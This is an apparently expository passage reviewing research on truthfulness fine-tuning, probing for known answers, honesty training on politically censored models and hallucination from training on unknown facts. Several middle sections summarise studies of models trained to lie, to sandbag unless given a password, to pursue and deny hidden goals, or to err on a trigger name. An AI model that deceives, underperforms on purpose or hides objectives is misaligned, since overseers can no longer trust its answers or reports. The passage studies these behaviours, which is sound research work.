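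Joshi and colleagues trained the model on two versions of this world. In one, A and B were truthful about all four operators and C about none, so the truthful sources formed a group. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful about two operators, with little overlap. The true reading of every operator still appeared in the training data, but no group of sources was consistently truthful.

When the truthful sources formed a group, the model consistently gave the true answer for G and the false answer for D on the fourth operator over ten runs. Without the group, the results varied widely, and the model tended to give false answers even for G, the most truthful source. The training source most like G agreed with it on two operators but used the false reading of the fourth, and the model followed that source.

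A related test with four sources and 8 to 20 operators gave a similar result. Probes trained on half of the operators predicted whether the model would answer truthfully on the other half. The probes did better when truthful sources formed a group, and their results varied more when there was no such group.

These experiments show that a model can generalise truthfulness to a new case if reliable sources form a recognisable group, and that having read the true answers somewhere is not enough. They also make the persona hypothesis less reassuring, because "true" in this world is only a label for the reading that one group of sources mostly uses. If Joshi and colleagues had swapped the labels, the model would have learned the same thing. If reliable sources all repeated a myth, a model that works this way would select the myth.

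Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether correct answers have any advantage of their own. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, without naming a source. He then measured the share of probability on the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)]

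The sum covers every error his program could have produced, so a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the two solutions were equally long. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution in either case.

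Training therefore filtered out some random errors but generally not consistent ones, although a single false rule of another kind did lose some probability. Myths are closer to consistent errors, because many people repeat the same version. The false readings in Joshi and colleagues' setup are also consistent, so the model needs another clue, such as who is speaking, to tell the two readings apart. Their setup makes that clue unusually easy to use by putting the source's name at the start of every equation, whereas a model reading the web would have to infer the source from the text.

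### Evidence that a model computes both answers

A model could infer a persona and then compute only the answer that fits it, or it could compute both answers and use the persona to select one. To find out which, Joshi and colleagues probed the arithmetic model at the equals sign, just before it answered. For the fourth operator, one probe predicted a digit of the true answer and another predicted a digit of the false answer. Control probes predicted the answer to an unrelated operation, to check whether a probe could compute answers itself from the numbers in the equation.

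| Probe predicts | D (untruthful) | E (mixed) | F (mixed) | G (truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 92.7% | 91.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Control for the true answer | 47.8% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 46.3% |
| False answer | 96.4% | 94.7% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| Control for the false answer | 24.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

The model had both answers available whichever source it was imitating. The probe read the true answer most easily when the model imitated G and the false answer most easily when it imitated D, but it could still read the true answer for D 93% of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may work so well for truthfulness because it "only has to change which answer the model picks". This is a possible mechanism for the claim that training works only for myths the model already represents as false, since training the model's choice would achieve nothing if it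 had only one answer to choose from.

However, the arithmetic model was never fine-tuned. The suggestion combines probe results from a tiny model with a change in behaviour in Alpaca, which nobody probed for both answers. Computing both answers also helped the arithmetic model during training, because its data contained both readings of every operator in similar amounts. A large model's training data may contain a myth thousands of times and its correction only rarely.

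Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. They tested it on a set of three-digit additions, balanced so that it got half of them wrong. Some probes read the first digit of the model's own answer from its activations with over 90% accuracy, and others read the first digit of the correct sum about as well. A probe that could only read the model's own answer would have identified the correct digit about half the time, so the activations carried information about the correct sum even when the model was about to give a wrong one.

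Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also checked whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. Probes could read the two numbers being added at layer 5 but could read the sum only much later, which suggests that the model was doing the addition. The researchers still think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information than that they read a clean copy of the correct answer. Addition errors also differ from myths in that no group of sources repeats them.

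Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually still found the correct answer when Bob was present. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can learn to state falsehoods while keeping the correct answers in its activations. But the model still needed those answers for prompts without Bob, so the training favored keeping them.

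Sometimes a model's choice is wrong only because its threshold is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered YES to every question in a balanced test of whether something was valid, and so got exactly half of them right. A model that must answer YES or NO gives each word a score, and its answer depends on the margin between them:

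m = score(YES) − score(NO), answer YES if m > 0

The margin was always above zero, but it was usually larger for valid cases than for invalid ones. It scored 0.887 at ranking valid cases above invalid ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered the margins so that they centred on zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The order of the cases stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

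Truthful fine-tuning might similarly raise the model's threshold for answering "yes" to questions like "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" If the model already favors "yes" more strongly for true claims than for myths, this will correct the myths and leave most true claims alone. Otherwise, it will make the model deny true claims along with the myths.

### When fine-tuning changes more than the choice

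According to the persona hypothesis, fine-tuning changes which answer a model selects but not what it knows. Some of the best evidence for this comes from training a model to say false things and then checking what it still represents as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking or sports. They made five sets of answers for each subject, from mildly wrong to absurd, and tested the model on new questions about the same subject.

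When the model answered in its own words, its answers were about as wrong as those in its training data, but when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect option, it still assigned the correct one a higher probability. The result is similar to that of Alpaca's untruthful training, but this model was far larger and newer, and the study also tested its knowledge, which the Alpaca study did not. The new questions shared no facts with the training examples, so the model had learned a general rule about giving wrong answers but could still identify the right ones.

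After training, the truth probe was worse at distinguishing the kind of wrong answer the model had been trained on from true answers, and the effect grew with how wrong the training answers were. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the model's final choice of words. But the probe may be partly responding to likelihood, since training had made wrong answers of that kind much more probable.

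The training data seems to affect how far the truth signal moves. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the same model false versions of 12 recent events, one at a time. They generated one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. They generated another by describing a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both sets contained only questions and answers. Both sets taught the model to state the false version. The probe usually scored the false version above the true one after training on the described-world answers, but the true version more often stayed ahead after training on the answers from the model told to assert the falsehood.

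Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar range in Llama 3.3 70B. Training the model to speak as a historical figure barely moved the truth probe. When they presented a once-believed falsehood as the trained model's own statement and then told it that many experts disagreed, it defended the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that are still true. After a more intensive method, which also trained the model to describe itself as the character, it defended falsehoods 62% of the time, and the probe scores for those claims moved about an eighth of the way from false to true.

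Light fine-tuning can thus change what a model says while leaving its truth signal almost intact, as the persona hypothesis requires. But these experiments all trained models toward falsehoods whose true versions the models had mostly already learned. Training a model to be truthful and then asking it about a myth whose correction it never learned would test whether the training works only for corrections the model has already learned. Joshi and colleagues predicted the outcome of this experiment but did not run it.

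## A test on suppressed facts: honesty training on models that censor political history

Experiments on myths rarely establish whether a model had the correct fact before training. This is easier to check in politically censored models. Several Chinese developers train their models to avoid topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or to give false answers about them, but the models sometimes answer correctly, so they must hold at least some of the facts. If training on unrelated examples of honesty makes them state these facts more often, the facts can't have come from the examples.

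Testing on facts that a model already holds also avoids confusing honesty with accuracy. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model could score higher just by learning more. On the paper's own test, which measures the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Such censorship still occurs in recent models. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims but only 18% of those involving factually grounded claims critical of China. Compliance dropped by less than 10 percentage points in ten of the 19 models tested.

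### Choosing questions that the model answers falsely

The main study is *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 12 topics, including Tiananmen Square, Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward, and had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each. They sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3-32B, and another model scored each answer from 0 (false) to 100 (correct). The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, 90 for the test and 10 for choosing settings. Refusals scored 50, so this selection favored questions that Qwen answered falsely over questions it declined.

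The researchers sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics, and split them into separate claims. A third model checked the claims, leaving more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about why the police detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then decided whether each of Qwen's answers stated, contradicted or omitted each fact. It also gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

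This procedure did not confirm that Qwen held every fact. The researchers wanted questions that Qwen sometimes answered correctly and sometimes falsely, but their selection rule did not require at least one correct answer to each. They also selected the questions using only Qwen3-32B, then used them to test a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The study therefore shows that the models hold many of the facts, but not which ones. It also has no comparison group of facts that the models lack. In the notation used for myths, the study can show that *k* is above zero but can't measure *n*.

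The models' judgments of their own answers are better evidence that they represent the false ones as false. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its answers as if another model had written them, it classified 81% of the untruthful ones as deceptive, but only 8% of the truthful ones. The smaller model classified 96% of its untruthful answers and 29% of its truthful ones as deceptive. The models therefore represent many of the censored facts but answer falsely about them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek-R1, found that the model's reasoning and final answers differed most on politically sensitive prompts, which suggests that some information reaches the reasoning but not the answer.

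Casademunt and colleagues also trained linear probes on neutral facts that the model had been told to state either accurately or inaccurately. On the censored topics, the probes' balanced accuracy (their average accuracy on truthful and untruthful answers) was 71% for the larger model and 83% for the smaller one. The same probes barely separated true from false answers on TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.53. This might mean that a model processes censored falsehoods, but not myths, as lies. However, the probes also scored only about 0.55 on the ten questions set aside for choosing settings, so the contrast is weak evidence.

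### Training on examples of honesty

The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored topics. In each example, the model first gave an answer, sometimes a deceptive one because it had been instructed to deceive. The user then asked whether the answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the model replied accurately. Casademunt and colleagues used up to 5,000 of these examples and trained only on the final reply in each. Qwen3-32B had generated the text, so the training could not have passed on facts from an uncensored model.

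To affect answers to the test questions, the training had to generalize to a new subject. It also had to generalize from admitting that an earlier answer was deceptive to answering honestly in the first place.

The researchers also tried few-shot prompting with 16 TruthfulQA questions. They used the model's own answers to these questions, after removing any that a judge model found untruthful. They then sampled ten answers to each test question and classified each reference fact as revealed, contradicted or never mentioned:

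| Method | 32B, revealed | 32B, contradicted | 32B, never mentioned | 8B, revealed | 8B, contradicted | 8B, never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| 16 TruthfulQA examples | 85.9% | 8.3% | 5.9% | 49.7% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

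In the most striking result, the smaller model revealed almost three times as many facts after fine-tuning and contradicted fewer than half as many. Guessing could not easily produce this many specific names, dates and events, so the model must have held most of them before training. Denials alone could not have produced this improvement either, though they can raise a score on TruthfulQA.

Fine-tuning helped the larger model much less. Letting the unchanged model reason before answering raised its share of revealed facts to 74.2%. The fine-tuned model scored 3 points higher, a gap about the size of the standard errors. For this model, the TruthfulQA examples worked better than fine-tuning.

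The smaller model's improvement is less impressive when measured on single answers. After fine-tuning, the share of reference facts in an average answer rose from 14% to 52%, and refusals fell from 18% to 1%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood fell only from 45% to 37%. Few-shot prompting did not reduce this last share for the smaller model, though it lowered it from 37% to 21% for the larger one. None of the methods in the study removed all the falsehoods.

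The TruthfulQA examples also raised the share of facts revealed over ten answers in much larger models, from 26% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1, from 41% to 87% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 40% to 67% for Qwen3.5-397B. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, so the examples seem to have affected how it interpreted the conversation.

### Whether the training taught honesty or weakened the censorship

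These gains may have little to do with learning a rule about honesty. Developers add censorship through later training, and further training of almost any kind might weaken it. Casademunt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on the Alpaca dataset, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses not designed to teach honesty. This also made the models more truthful about the censored topics, although training on honesty data could help more.

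In a second control, the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the responses with new ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developer's models are also censored. Training on this version gave no improvement. The honesty score was lower than before training according to the paper's main text, but close to the unchanged model's according to its appendix. If any further training were enough to weaken the censorship, this version should have helped too.

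Something about the original responses must therefore have mattered. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these responses may have moved the models toward "non-Chinese values". This would fit the persona hypothesis, because the responses could have made the models imitate an assistant that discusses these subjects openly. The models would then state more facts without having learned any general rule about truth.

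Few-shot prompting has a similar problem. Examples of random chat produced much of the improvement that the TruthfulQA examples did. The researchers attribute most of the gain to filling the prompt with earlier conversation, which seems to disrupt the censorship whatever the topic. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and declined at 32. If the model were learning a rule, we would expect more examples to help, or at least not to hurt.

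The evidence that the models held the facts still stands, because random chat contains no more information about Tiananmen Square than honesty examples do, but the evidence about what the training taught is weaker. The honesty data probably had some effect of its own on the smaller model, but we can't tell from the study how much of the rise from 26.5% to 73.2% came from learning to be honest.

### Honesty training on other models that hold the truth

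*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports a broader comparison with more controls. It covers five settings in which a Claude model states falsehoods despite evidence that it has the correct information. Two settings used the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other three used models fine-tuned to lie about or conceal something.

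In one setting, Claude answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were worded neutrally but incorrectly when the user seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose. In another, the researchers had trained Claude to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password. For these two settings, they sorted the questions by what the model could do before the intervention. They kept a question x only if

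A_before(x, neutral) ≥ 0.75

where A is the share of correct answers over repeated samples, and "neutral" means the harmless wording or the version with the password. They then counted the model as honest on that question after the intervention if

A_after(x, pressure) ≥ A_before(x, neutral) − 0.2

where "pressure" means the harmful wording or the version without the password. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time under neutral conditions must therefore get it right at least 70% of the time under pressure. Because Wang and colleagues dropped the questions that the model could not answer reliably, their study also gives *k* without *n*.

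They fine-tuned the models on two kinds of confession, both unrelated to the test settings. In one, the model disclosed harmful instructions it had received, such as an instruction to play down problems with a car's brakes. In the other, it admitted that its previous answer had been dishonest. The average honesty rate across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so forgetting earlier training can't explain the whole gain. These results are therefore better evidence for a general lesson about honesty than the Qwen results.

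The gains varied between settings. The best combination reached about 80% or more in three of them, but recovered only 58% of the password-locked model's performance. It did worst with a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of the easier settings, in which instructions pressured the model to lie, closely resembled some of the training data, so that result is weaker evidence that the training generalizes.

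Wang and colleagues argue that the rise in honesty is evidence that the models already had the knowledge, because the training data didn't contain it. Since they use this result to infer that the knowledge exists, it can't also test whether the method works only where the knowledge exists. Simhi and colleagues' steering experiment has the same limitation.

The three models trained to lie or conceal also pose a problem, because a model trained to deny something may learn to repeat the denial without representing it as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. This is another reason to study censored models, whose false answers come from ordinary commercial development.

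In *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), the model almost certainly had the information, because the researchers put it in the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with an objective, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep the objective secret.

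When asked afterwards, the original model never admitted to a secret objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always did. The F1 score for detecting such objectives from the model's answers rose from 0 to 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Learning to admit factual errors thus carried over to a very different kind of disclosure. However, reporting an instruction that is still in the prompt is probably easier than recalling a fact from training, and in this test no popular error competes with the right answer.

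### How suppression differs from an absorbed myth

A censored falsehood and a myth can look the same in a model's output, but they usually have different origins. In the simplest case of censorship, a model learns the correct fact from its original training text, and later training teaches it to say something else on certain topics. With a myth, the original text makes the false answer likely, so there may be no later training to counteract.

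*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports this account for Qwen2.5. The researchers fine-tuned the base model, the version before chat training, until its activations on harmless prompts matched those of the chat version. The match carried over to other prompts except those on politically sensitive Chinese topics. Llama 2 showed no such gap under the same procedure. Qwen's later training therefore changed how the model handled these topics, though the comparison can't show whether the developers intended this.

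The division isn't complete, since official accounts also appear in the text that models learn from. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 31 politically sensitive facts by computing

margin = log P(true statement) − max log P(false statement)

where the maximum is over several false alternatives. A positive margin means that the model finds the true statement more likely than any of them. The margin was positive for 8 of 9 neutrally worded facts but for only 6 of 22 more pointed ones. As this was a base model, some of its preference for official accounts may have come from the original text, as a myth would.

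But the pointed statements mostly expressed different facts, not the same facts in sharper words, so the model may not have known some of them. The margin also adds up log probabilities over all the words in a statement, which puts longer statements at a disadvantage.

When censorship comes from later training, honesty training has an easier task than it does with myths. Ordinary training on trivia or search questions did not make Joshi and colleagues' model more truthful about myths, while ordinary instruction data made Qwen more truthful about censored history. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ, but it suggests that a myth the model represents as false could be harder to correct than a political fact it has learned to suppress.

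## Training on facts the model does not know

People who write truthful answers for training rarely know which ones the model already represents as true. Training on those answers teaches the model to use that knowledge, but training on correct answers that are new to the model may teach it something else. Other facts in the training set could therefore cause truthfulness training to fail on a myth that the model already represents as false.

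### How a correct answer can teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a talk in 2023. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a language model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of facts from its original training, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to turn this graph into answers. If a training example gives "sci-fi" as the genre of Star Wars and the model has that fact, it learns to report what is in the graph. If another example gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the film isn't in the graph, the model learns to make answers up.

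Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had described a more general form of the problem. When a model imitates a person who knows more than it does, it has to fill in whatever the person knew. If h is the missing information, the best imitation gives a text x the probability

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

where P(h) is how likely each possibility is according to the model, and P(x | h) is how likely the person would be to write x if h were true. Sampling from this is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it. Nothing in the text shows that the model guessed.

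Training on the correction "No, cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis" teaches a model that already knows this fact to state it. But if a model knows nothing about SOS, training it on "SOS stood for nothing" may teach it to give confident corrections whether or not it has any basis for them. Both examples are accurate, so someone checking a myth dataset for accuracy would approve both.

### Sorting the training facts

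Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on trivia. They first sorted questions by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google model, answered them before fine-tuning. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four example questions, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They call the resulting four categories SliCK:

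| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other subjects. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy typically peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. With longer training, the unknown examples lowered accuracy. When they made up half of the set, it fell from 43.0% at the peak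 to 38.8% after 50 passes.

A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = β₀ + β_kn · N_kn / |D| + β_unk · N_unk / |D|

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the training set. The fitted values were 36.9 for β₀, 7.3 for β_kn and −8.3 for β_unk, in percentage points. Learning an unknown example therefore lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. On kinds of question absent from the training data, the two effects were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0. Training on the locations of obscure places thus made the model slightly worse at saying who founded a company. The length of training can't explain the harm, because accuracy hardly fell when Gekhman and colleagues trained for just as long on known examples alone.

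They also trained on one category at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent, at the peak except in the last column:

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown | All, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.0 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 35.4 |
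| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 41.8 |

Training on a single category of facts worked best with MaybeKnown, the facts the model got right with only some prompts. Training on the facts the model knew most reliably worked less well, mainly because the model did worse on facts it knew less reliably. After 50 passes through unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had answered correctly with every prompt before training.

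Before training, the model gave no correct greedy answers to either the WeaklyKnown or the Unknown questions. The table shows that after training on the natural mix, it answered 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown questions and 1.8% of the Unknown questions correctly. In the notation used for myths, *k* is about 14% and *n* about 2%. This supports the weak form of the claim for trivia and comes close to supporting the strong form, since a few lucky guesses could account for most of the 1.8%. But *n* could be much higher for myths, because a plain "no" is often enough to reject one.

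### How training can push a stored fact aside

A model can also lose access to facts that remain stored in its weights. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, explained how in a model with a single attention layer. Each question consists of a subject s, such as Vanessa Angel, and a token p for the type of question, such as "occupation". The mechanism works as follows:

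1. The model divides its attention between s and p.
2. Each of the two adds to the scores of possible answers. The subject's contribution to the correct answer a is the fact's salience, S = φ(a)ᵀ W φ(s), where φ turns a token into a vector and the matrix W stores the associations. Salience tends to grow with the number of times the fact appeared in the original training.
3. The question type raises the scores of answers that are common for such questions, such as "actor" for occupations.
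4. Fine-tuning moves attention toward whichever of the two does more to reduce the error on the training example. For a fact with low salience, this is usually the question type.
5. The token p appears in every question of that type, so the shift reduces attention to every subject, including those whose facts the model stores well.
6. A wrong answer can win once attention to the subject falls below d/S, where d is a constant. Facts with low salience therefore fail first, although W still contains them.

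The fourth and fifth steps follow from the change that training makes to the attention weights:

change ∝ (s_rel − p_rel) · [φ(s)φ(p)ᵀ − φ(p)φ(p)ᵀ]

Here s_rel and p_rel measure how much the subject and the question type would each help with the training answer. The first product in the brackets increases attention to the subject, and the second governs attention to the question type. If s_rel is smaller than p_rel, the sign flips and attention to the subject decreases.

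Ghosal and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They built two training sets in which every answer was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set asked about popular subjects and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. They tested the model only on questions with other answers, so it couldn't score by repeating those three. It got 20.1% right before training, 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. It also attended less to the subject after training on the obscure set, as the explanation predicts. The two versions did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap came from the less popular ones.

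The researchers used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well the model stored each fact, so the model may not have stored some of the obscure facts at all. But in their simulations, where the model could recall every fact before fine-tuning, training on rarely seen facts still did more harm.

The mechanism also suggests that a model could learn to answer "no" habitually, based on the form of a question like "Can X cure Y?", while giving little attention to X and Y. Ghosal and colleagues did not test such questions.

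### How robust the difference is

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between known and unknown training facts in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the correct answers to either 2,500 questions it had answered correctly or 2,500 it had answered incorrectly. On 2,000 other questions, the model scored 33.0% after training on known facts, 27.6% after training on unknown facts and 29.3% after training on a mixture.

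But even the known facts may have taught the model little more than how to format its answers. These scores require an exact match. If an answer counts whenever it contains the correct name, the original model scored 35.2%, slightly more than the 33.9% it scored after training on known facts. (The original model gave longer answers, which had more chances to include the name.)

The gap also depends on how researchers test the model. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned newer Llama and Mistral models on known or unknown facts, then tested them with and without examples in the prompt, some of which included written-out reasoning. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with training stopped early:

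| Dataset for training and testing | Unknown facts, question only | Known facts, question only | Unknown facts, with examples | Known facts, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 28.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 43.5% |
| PopQA | 31.3% | 36.8% | 39.8% | 38.8% |
| MMLU | 34.9% | 37.5% | 54.8% | 67.6% |

On EntityQuestions, a dataset that Gekhman and colleagues also used, examples in the prompt reduced the gap from 12 points to 2. On PopQA they slightly reversed it. Training on unknown facts had therefore mostly made the model's knowledge harder to retrieve, as Ghosal and colleagues' explanation implies. But on MMLU, the examples widened the gap. Gong and colleagues reported results for whichever of three sets of examples worked best for the model trained on unknown facts, so the narrowing looks somewhat larger than it would with an arbitrary set.

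The gap also shrank as the test questions became less like the training questions. After training on EntityQuestions, it was 9 points on other questions from that dataset, 4 points on PopQA and 1 point on MMLU. It's unclear how large the gap would be for a new myth, which may share the wording of the training questions but none of their subject matter.

### Guessing or interference

Newer experiments confirm the harm, but researchers disagree about its cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. They tested the models on other facts that the models had reliably known before fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on these facts rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When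 the researchers trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed high.

If the unknown examples did their damage by teaching the model to guess, the names in them shouldn't matter. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with realistic names but by no more than 4 with codes. With 10,000 facts, mixing more code into the names steadily reduced the drop in accuracy, from 10.3 points to 2.1.

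They explain this as interference between similar names. If k_new and k_old are the model's internal vectors for a new place and a familiar one, learning that the new place is in Greece changes the score of "Greece" for the familiar place by roughly

change ≈ η · c · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and c depends on the answers involved. Bergadena's vector is similar to Milan's, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece. The vector for a random code overlaps less with Milan's, so it has less effect.

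This is good evidence that guessing can't fully explain lost facts. It is weaker evidence against Schulman's argument, which is mainly about what a model does when it lacks a fact. A model might also learn to guess about realistic names while treating codes as a separate kind of question.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide better evidence on guessing. They split the answers in a real instruction dataset into separate claims and checked whether Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, could consistently recall each one. It could recall 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They then built three training sets with the same 302 refusals but different proportions of known claims in the other answers, and asked the resulting models for 500 short biographies:

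| Known share of the knowledge claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same examples of refusing, but the two trained partly or wholly on unknown claims almost never refused, as Schulman's argument predicts. Training on the half-unknown set did nearly as much harm as training on the wholly unknown one. The sets also differed in the number of claims per answer, which Becker and colleagues did not control.

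Having the model write its own training answers doesn't reliably avoid the problem. When Becker and colleagues replaced the dataset's answers to factual questions with the base model's answers, accuracy did not improve, probably because those answers contained errors too.

### A myth dataset with 3,000 corrections

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 3,000 truthful corrections of myths, including 600 that the model does not know. That share, one fifth, is realistic because it is close to what Becker and colleagues found in ordinary instruction data, though myth corrections might differ.

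The model could eventually memorize the 600 corrections without being able to use them elsewhere. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught models new biomedical and academic facts. The models could recite at least 97% of the facts, but when a question required combining two of them, the models answered correctly 5% to 18% of the time. A model might learn to say that SOS stood for nothing and still write a story in which a sailor explains what the letters stand for.

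For the other myths, Gekhman and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate. Learning all 600 unknown corrections would lower accuracy by about 1.7 points (8.3 × 0.2) on similar questions and 0.6 points on different kinds of question. Learning the 2,400 known corrections would raise it by 5.8 and 2.6 points, respectively. Training would therefore still help overall, and stopping early would avoid most of the loss.

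The average may hide a larger loss on the myths that matter most, those the model represents as false but still repeats. In the trivia experiments, the model kept its secure facts after short training on unknown examples but got worse on less secure ones. If these myths behave like less secure facts, the 600 examples would do most of their damage to the model's answers about them. An experimenter might then conclude that the model never had correct information about these myths, when the training had actually made that information harder to retrieve.

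Where the model has no information about a myth, the 600 examples would make it more likely to invent a correction, such as another false expansion of SOS to replace "Save Our Ship". The developer could instead change the 600 answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

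Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention layers is another option. Their model still learned to answer questions in the required format, but it picked up just 1% of the unknown facts, and accuracy on other known facts stayed at 93%. A smaller dataset might also be enough. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that accuracy on trivia peaked at 240 training examples and often fell with more. With 1,920 examples, the result depended heavily on how well the model already knew the facts.

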